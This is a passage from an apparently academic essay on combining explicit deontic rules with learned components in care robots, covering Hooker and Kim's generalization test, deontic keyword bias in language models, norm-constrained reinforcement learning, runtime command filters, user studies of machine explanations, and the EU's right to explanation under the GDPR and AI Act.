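2. The generalization principle produces the test proposition that a siren could still save time if every ambulance used one on every trip.
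3. A learned model estimates how drivers would react, and predicts that most would ignore sirens.
4. The test proposition is false, so the plan is unethical.

Kim and colleagues think a program could carry out the second step, although the utility principle makes this harder. They also conclude that the part of a machine that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of rules, because their tests apply to action plans. A machine built this way could explain every step except the third.

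That step is harder to check than the robot's judgement about a refusal. People can listen to recordings of patients and mark the network's mistakes. But no city has let every ambulance use its siren on every trip, so the model must extrapolate from places where misuse was rarer or from drivers' answers to a survey. Nobody can measure its error rate for a city where every ambulance does this. The same is true of any test proposition about what would happen if everyone adopted a plan that few people now follow.

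The division also requires the learned part to deal only with facts. Kim and colleagues raise this point against another hybrid proposal, by Thomas Arnold and others, in which ethical rules limit what a machine learns from watching people. They ask what is left for the machine to learn. If it includes ethical norms, the designers are again deriving "ought" from "is". The same question applies to their own method. A network could learn to judge whether consent was informed from examples that people had labelled, but the labels would contain those people's views about how much a patient needs to understand. This would bring back the Andersons' method unacknowledged, and the trace would show only "consent: yes".

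#### When the network chooses the act

In an endnote to their 2019 paper, Hooker and Kim remark that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, "rather than a reason for it". They consider an ambulance whose network decides when to use the siren, and write its plan roughly as follows:

*If a network with this design, trained in this way on these data, indicates that the siren should be used, use the siren.*

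A designer would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed this network. Hooker and Kim expect this to be difficult because nobody can see how the network works. Part of this is easier than they suggest, because engineers could run the network on 10,000 recorded trips without an emergency and count how often it chose the siren. If it did so on 3% of them, other drivers would probably go on making way, and the plan would pass.

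But the count would not show what the 300 trips had in common. Perhaps they came at the end of a shift, when the crew wanted to get home. When the human driver was late for the boss, Hooker and Kim could ask for the driver's real reasons, but with a network there may be no reasons to find, only a pattern in the training data.

Their remark is a weaker objection when a network supplies a fact, as the refusal network does for one condition of an action plan, than when a network replaces the plan, as the siren network does. The refusal network's score of 0.93 causes the robot's report, but it is also evidence of a refusal, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. A designer who knows the network's error rate has a reason to rely on the score.

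Kim and colleagues mention another option: extracting rules that approximate a network's output and testing those. The rules would be readable, but they would not have produced the decisions. If they matched the network on 95 trips out of 100, they would give a false explanation of the other five, which might be the trips people complained about.

### What "must" does to a language model

Learned systems could also help to write the rules. A care home's policies are in English, and a language model could translate them into deontic logic far faster than a logician. It would first have to recognize which sentences state obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this on 445 items from each of several datasets. One of these, the commonsense set, described situations without any real obligation. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to the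 sentences and asked language models whether each sentence was deontic. In a separate comparison, people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated obligations from 0 (none) to 5 (clear). The results for the commonsense sentences were:

| | Without the added word | With the added word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, share judged deontic | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, share judged deontic | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, average rating | 0.10 | 4.90 |
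| People, average rating | 1.90 | 3.33 |

The words swayed people too, but much less. "Must" had the strongest effect on the models and "have to" the weakest.

Some of these answers may not have been mistakes. "You must carry an umbrella" states an obligation, even if no such obligation exists, so a model could reasonably call the sentence deontic. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the commonsense sentences, with or without the added words. The added words still influenced several other models' answers.

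Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevented a person from fulfilling an obligation, and asked the models whether the person still had to comply. The added words made little difference to the answers, so they seem to affect how models label a sentence more than how models reason about a conflict. Giving the models two examples of each kind of sentence and asking them to reason reduced the average share of commonsense sentences judged deontic from 88% to 28%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

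However, a translator has to get the labelling right. "Staff should offer a biscuit with the medicine" is friendly advice, and if a model turned it into an obligation, the robot would report nurses who forgot the biscuit.

The translator must then choose a logical form, where small words cause trouble. Suppose the policy is "Tell the nurse only if the patient has consented." Let c be "the patient has consented" and t "the robot tells the nurse". Two translations look plausible:

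- ¬c → O¬t: without consent, the robot ought not to tell the nurse.
- c → Ot: with consent, the robot ought to tell the nurse.

The first formula is correct. The second reverses the policy's meaning, because it creates a duty to tell where the policy gave only permission, and it does not protect patients who have not consented. A theorem prover would accept either, since both are consistent. Provers such as Hyper can only check formulas against each other, so somebody who understands both the formula and the English sentence has to compare them. If nobody does, the robot may give a valid proof and a faithful trace based on a rule the home never adopted.

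### Norms as limits on what a machine learns

Another way to combine the two is to let a machine learn how to act, but constrain it with formal norms. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that earns more reward the faster it gives a medicine reminder, helps with a shower and makes breakfast. The household also expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and the medicine to follow breakfast except on fasting days. A single reward that balances all this is hard to design, so Makarova and Abbas use the reward only for the tasks and write the norms in logic.

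Their method handles norms of the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), which means that with a probability of at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true. For example, a norm could require a probability of at least 90% that a robot hits nobody before it reaches the patient. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In each state, calculate the probability of satisfying the norm after each available action.
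3. Discard actions for which this probability is below λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas argue that this always ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by changing only one action. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changing several actions at once.

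They tried the method on two very small models, where they could find the best policy by checking every possible one. On the four-state model, it found the best policy for both norms they tested. On the six-state model, in which a robot crosses a grid with a hazard, it got stuck on a worse policy for both norms. Letting the program choose some actions at random helped it escape, but for the harder norm, even with the best setting, it reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

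The third step also has a gap as printed. The norm concerns the probability from the starting point, but the step checks it separately from each state. Suppose that λ is 90% and the robot has a 95% chance of getting down a crowded corridor without hitting anyone. Beyond the corridor, a slow route to the patient is perfectly safe, while a fast route is safe 92% of the time and earns more reward:

| Route after the corridor | Probability from the end of the corridor | Probability from the start |
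|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100% | 95% |
| Fast | 92% | 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% |

The robot starts with the slow route, which satisfies the norm. The method allows the fast route because 92% is above 90%, so the robot switches to it and breaks the norm. Checking the probability from the start after every change would prevent this. Makarova and Abbas did check that their final policies satisfied the norms, so the gap may not affect their experiments.

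With that repair, the method would give a guarantee about the model. Whether the guarantee also holds on the ward depends on the model's probabilities and on the labels that mark some states as collisions, and the method takes both as given. For example, if the fast route is safe only 80% of the time but the model uses a higher figure, the calculation will not reveal the error.

The norm also provides only part of an explanation. The robot could explain that it avoided the fast route because the risk of hitting someone was too high, but if asked why it chose one permitted action over another, it could say only that the expected reward was higher.

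### A filter on the network's commands

A rule layer can also act while the machine is running, by checking each command before the motors carry it out. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that works with any learned policy and needs no access to its inner workings. When the policy proposes a command u₀, the filter replaces it with the command u that minimizes:

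(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps u close to the original command. Ψ(u) measures how badly u violates the norms, and η sets the weight of that violation. Batzorig and colleagues describe the result as the smallest change that makes the command acceptable, but this is true only if η is large enough. Suppose that the speed limit near patients is 1 metre per second, Ψ is the excess over the limit, and the network's command is 2. The minimum is at u = 2 − η/2, as long as this is not below the limit. If η is 1, the filter lets the robot travel at 1.5, which is still too fast. If η is 2, the filter slows the robot to 1, but it would reduce a command of 3 only to 2.

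A stricter kind of filter, which engineers call a shield, treats the limit as absolute. If the speed limit and the data on people's locations are correct, a shield can guarantee that no command to exceed the limit reaches the motors, whatever the network proposes. This guarantee is probably the most valuable thing a rule layer can offer, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

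But a filter has to rely on an estimate of the robot's surroundings. If the camera misses a patient standing in a doorway, the filter won't apply the limit and will pass the command to travel at 2 metres per second. A filter that only blocks commands also can't supply one that the network never gives, such as calling the nurse when a patient collapses.

The filter's trace faithfully records what the filter did and why. It can show, for example, that the filter reduced the speed from 2 to 1 because the camera had detected a patient nearby. But it cannot show why the network proposed a speed of 2 with a patient nearby, which an engineer would need to know to prevent it from happening again.

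## What rule-based explanations do for people, and what the law requires

An engineer can check that a trace is faithful by changing a fact and rerunning the program, but finding out whether the trace helps a patient takes an experiment with people. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) expect explanations to matter most where values are at stake. They argue that people put up with a satnav that picks strange routes but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why. They also concede that derivations from explicit rules can be hard to follow.

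An explanation might lead people to accept a decision, or to feel that they understand the machine, without enabling them to predict its behaviour or dispute its mistakes. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) found that most user studies of explainable AI (XAI) relied on people's own ratings. It also cites a survey of 62 articles, of which 97% stressed that explanations serve a user's need but 41% had not tested their explanations on users.

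### What persuaded the auditors

Clancey's experience with MYCIN suggested that experts want the reasons behind a rule as well as the rule. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this in a laboratory with twenty practising auditors. The auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, which offered traces, justifications and explanations of its strategy.

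Suppose such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover customers' unpaid bills. A trace might show a rule about overdue invoices and how many there are. A justification might add that customers seldom pay invoices more than a year old. An explanation of strategy might give the reason the system examined unpaid bills first.

Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's view, though twenty people is a small sample. Ye and Johnson expect the result to apply in other fields where decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Ethical decisions fit that description well. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief, and when nobody can easily verify the advice, a persuasive justification for bad advice could do a lot of harm.

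### The robot that would not steal a watch

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, worked with explicit norms. Their example is a simulated robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it could walk out with the other without paying. It has two rules, written in a logic of time:

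- ⟨o⟩ G ¬( leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o) )
- ⟨o⟩ F ( leave ∧ holding(o) )

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The brackets around o tell the robot to count the objects for which the rule fails. The first rule therefore counts thefts, and the second counts things left behind. The ban on theft has a higher priority, so the robot first minimizes thefts and only then the number of things left behind:

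| What the robot does | Thefts | Things left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and takes the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The top two options are equally good, and the robot buys the glasses. In one dialogue, a person asks why it didn't leave with both the glasses and the watch. The robot answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. When asked how it would have done so, it describes picking up both, buying the watch and leaving. When asked which rule that would have broken, it replies that it would have left with glasses it had not bought. The person asks how that would have been worse, and the robot answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

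Kasenberg and colleagues compared these dialogues with two simpler versions. One gave only a bare appeal to the rules, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." The other had the same content as the full dialogues but used nearly raw formulas, such as "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses". They recruited participants online, and 89 provided usable data. Each read five transcripts and rated three statements on a five-point scale of agreement:

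| Statement | Overall effect of version | Full dialogue against raw formulas | Full dialogue against bare appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001, η² = .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001, η² = .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005, η² = .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

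F compares the differences between the groups with the spread of ratings within them. η² is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the version people read, which is about a quarter for the first two ratings and an eighth for trust. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions had the same effect.

The full dialogues did significantly better on every comparison except the last, where the p-value of .060 misses the usual threshold of .05. Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the study confirmed their hypothesis that the full dialogues would produce greater trust than either simpler version. Their figures support this only for the comparison with the raw formulas.

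The simpler versions were also weak comparisons. The bare appeal left out the follow-up questions, so people may have preferred the full dialogue just because it gave more information. The raw version, as printed, contains a mistake. When asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have made the formula for leaving with everything false, but it had already done that by leaving without the watch. The word should be "true", so this error, rather than the logical style, may have confused some readers.

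#### Feeling that one understands

All three measures are self-reports. Nobody asked the participants to predict what the robot would do next, and the dialogue doesn't tell them something they would need to know to do so, which is that no number of things left behind can outweigh a theft. The robot would refuse to steal one thing even if stealing it let the robot bring home ten more. A second robot could instead add up penalties, with 5 for a theft and 1 for each thing left behind. It would also refuse to steal in the case of the glasses and the watch, because 5 is more than 1, but it would steal to bring home ten more things, because 5 is less than 10.

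Both robots could truthfully explain that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. Someone who read this explanation would still not know whether the robot steals, even if they strongly agreed that they understood how it makes decisions.

The English translation also changes the second rule. The formula requires the robot to bring as many things as possible, but the robot says that it "must leave the store while holding everything". Kasenberg and colleagues chose this wording to keep the sentences simple, though it suggests that bringing one thing is no better than bringing none.

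Another of the dialogues would be more useful to someone with a complaint. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. An owner who needed the watch more then knows that nothing in the rules favoured the glasses, and can ask for a rule that favours the watch. But if the owner asks why stealing is worse than coming home without the watch, the robot can only repeat its ranking.

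### Advice with the wrong threshold

van der Waa and colleagues tested what people could do with an explanation. In their experiments, a fictitious system advises people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined that they did. Some saw explanations based on rules, some saw explanations based on examples, and others saw only the advice. An explanation based on rules gave the threshold that separated the advice from the alternative. For example, it might explain that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. An explanation based on examples described a similar past case where the same advice had been right, and a different case where the other advice had been.

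The first experiment measured understanding in 45 people. They saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then had to predict its advice in 30 new situations and pick the factor that decided it. Rules had a small positive effect on understanding. According to notes on *Evaluating XAI*, people who saw rules were better at picking the decisive factor, but neither style of explanation enabled people to predict the system's advice.

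The second experiment, with 45 other people, measured whether they followed bad advice. The researchers gave the system some wrong thresholds:

| Factor | Correct threshold | System's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise, which calls for a lower dose | more than 17 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Temperature, which calls for a higher dose | above 26°C | above 31°C |
| Expected tension, which calls for a higher dose | above 3 ("a little tense") | above 4 ("quite tense") |

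Participants first practiced on 18 situations, learning after each decision whether it was right. The system's advice was wrong in six of them. They then made 30 decisions with the system's help. Explanations based on rules and explanations based on examples both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to more correct decisions than the advice alone. The researchers had expected examples to be persuasive but rules to have little persuasive power.

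Suppose someone plans 18 minutes of exercise. The correct rule calls for a lower dose, but the system's rule does not. The system could faithfully explain that it would have advised a lower dose if the exercise had lasted more than 20 minutes. This explanation includes the wrong number, but a person can spot the error only by knowing or working out the right one. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that neither style of explanation helped because both gave details of a single decision without the underlying rationale or causes. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also left out the rationale.

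The experiments had limits. If the groups were equal, only 15 people saw each style, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the output of a real system. People with diabetes might also have been more suspicious of a dose that seemed wrong. Still, this is the most useful of the three studies for judging Hooker and Kim's claim that citing a rule explains a decision, because it compared what people felt with what they could do:

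| Study | Acceptance or trust | Felt understanding | Ability to use the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Johnson | Change in belief in the system's conclusions | | |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Rated trust that the robot obeys norms | Rated understanding of its message and its decisions | |
| van der Waa and colleagues | How often people copied the advice | Rated understanding of the system | Predicting advice, finding the decisive factor and deciding correctly |

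Rejecting wrong advice was the closest task in these tests to contesting a decision. A patient contesting a decision has to do more, because someone else has already made it and the patient must find grounds for changing it.

### The customer who was refused a phone contract

European law treats the ability to contest a decision as the main purpose of explaining it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a disagreement among scholars over whether this is a full right to an explanation or only a very limited right to be informed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that it is "a genuine right to an explanation".

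A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

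An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that the woman should receive from the agency the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

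The Court of Justice answered that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her personal data it had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it had used them. The court also held that handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the process does not excuse a company from the duty to explain.

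The judges suggested that in a case like this it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An account citing equal weights and good credit could not explain why the company had turned her down, and the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain how it reached the result of the real assessment. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that accuracy is not enough, because people need an explanation they can act on, for example by disputing the decision or having an error corrected.

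A company that considers its rules a trade secret must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. The judgment rules out a national law that generally refuses access when it would reveal a trade secret. The maker of a care robot therefore could not keep its rules from patients simply by calling them confidential.

### Article 86 and its dates

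The GDPR right in this case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions that an organization makes on the basis of an AI system's output, so a human may make the final choice. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, these conditions must hold:

- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those under point 2 of that list.
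- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU law does not already give them the same right elsewhere.

The organization that uses the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The legal provision does not mention challenges, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it serves the same purpose as the right under the GDPR.

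The date from which Article 86 applies is harder to determine. An amendment in July 2026 postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, starts the Act on 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not one of them, so it has formally applied since that date. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Until then, an organization could argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet, so nobody can use the right. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses. In the meantime, the GDPR gives people a firmer basis for seeking an explanation.

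Under the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installed a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

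A rule-based machine can still fall under the Act. The amendment's codes for types of AI technology include symbolic AI and expert systems, although a very simple program might not count as an AI system. A robot that reminds people to take medicine does not obviously fit Annex III, which covers uses such as employment, education and access to essential services.

### Giving a patient a deontic trace

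Suppose that a care home's software automatically cancels a patient's weekend with family if the patient refuses a dose and has agreed to this policy. Let r be "the patient refused the dose", c "the patient agreed to the policy" and x "the software cancels the weekend". The home's rule is O(x|r ∧ c). If losing the weekend counts as a significant effect, the GDPR right applies, and the home could respond in several ways:

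| What the home gives the patient | Would it satisfy the judgment? |
|---|---|
| The formula O(x\|r ∧ c) | No, because most patients cannot read it |
| The whole proof, with a log of every step from the microphone onwards | No, because it is not concise |
| "You agreed to this policy in March and refused Thursday's dose. We cancel weekends when both are true." | Probably, because it identifies the data and how the software used them |
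| The same statement, with "If you had taken the dose, your weekend would have gone ahead." | More likely still, because it also describes a change that would have led to a different result |

The third response is essentially Hooker and Kim's action plan with the patient's facts filled in. The judgment favours them on this point, because a rule in plain words helps the patient more than its modal formula or a proof. Their maximality requirement also helps, since a rule for one patient and one weekend would hardly be a principle.

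For the last response, the software can change r to "the patient took the dose" and run the rule again. This is easy with two conditions, but a further fact can defeat a conditional obligation, as in the case of the missed reminder. Here, the patient might already have received the medicine by injection. A trace lists the facts that led to the cancellation, so it won't mention an injection that nobody recorded, even though that injection is the patient's best ground for a challenge. An explanation meant to help people contest decisions should therefore include the main exceptions as well as the conditions that applied.

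The patient's words also count as personal data. If a neural network classified "Not now, maybe after the news" as a refusal, the trace would record r and perhaps the network's score of 0.93. The patient could not learn from either how the software used those words, and the network's complexity would not excuse the home from explaining it. The home could play the recording to the patient, then remove "Not now" and report whether the network still classified the rest as a refusal. The GDPR separately entitles people to see data about them and check that the data are accurate, so the patient could also challenge r.

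The judgment does not require the home to prove that its policy is good. A lender, like the bank in Dowek's example, could truthfully explain that it rejected people for their eye colour, and this could meet the duty to explain even if other laws prohibited the rule. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the law should require justifiable AI instead of explainable AI. The GDPR already lets people obtain human intervention and contest the decision, and the home may have to defend its policy if someone does. A proof that the policy respects autonomy could then help, if the home also defended the proof's premises.

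It is unclear how much the kind of explanation the judges suggested would help the patient. It describes the change that would have led to a different result, which is very close to the rule-based style that van der Waa and colleagues tested. That style improved understanding only slightly and seemed to make people more willing to follow wrong advice. A patient who has lost a weekend has a stronger motive to look for mistakes than a volunteer choosing an imaginary dose, but a clear explanation may also make the patient more willing to accept the cancellation.

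If a nurse cancels the weekend after reading the robot's report, the decision may no longer be solely automated. Article 86 is meant for such cases, if the system is listed in Annex III. The home would then have to explain what part the report played and what else the nurse considered. The robot's trace could show what it reported and why, but only the nurse could explain how much the report influenced the decision.
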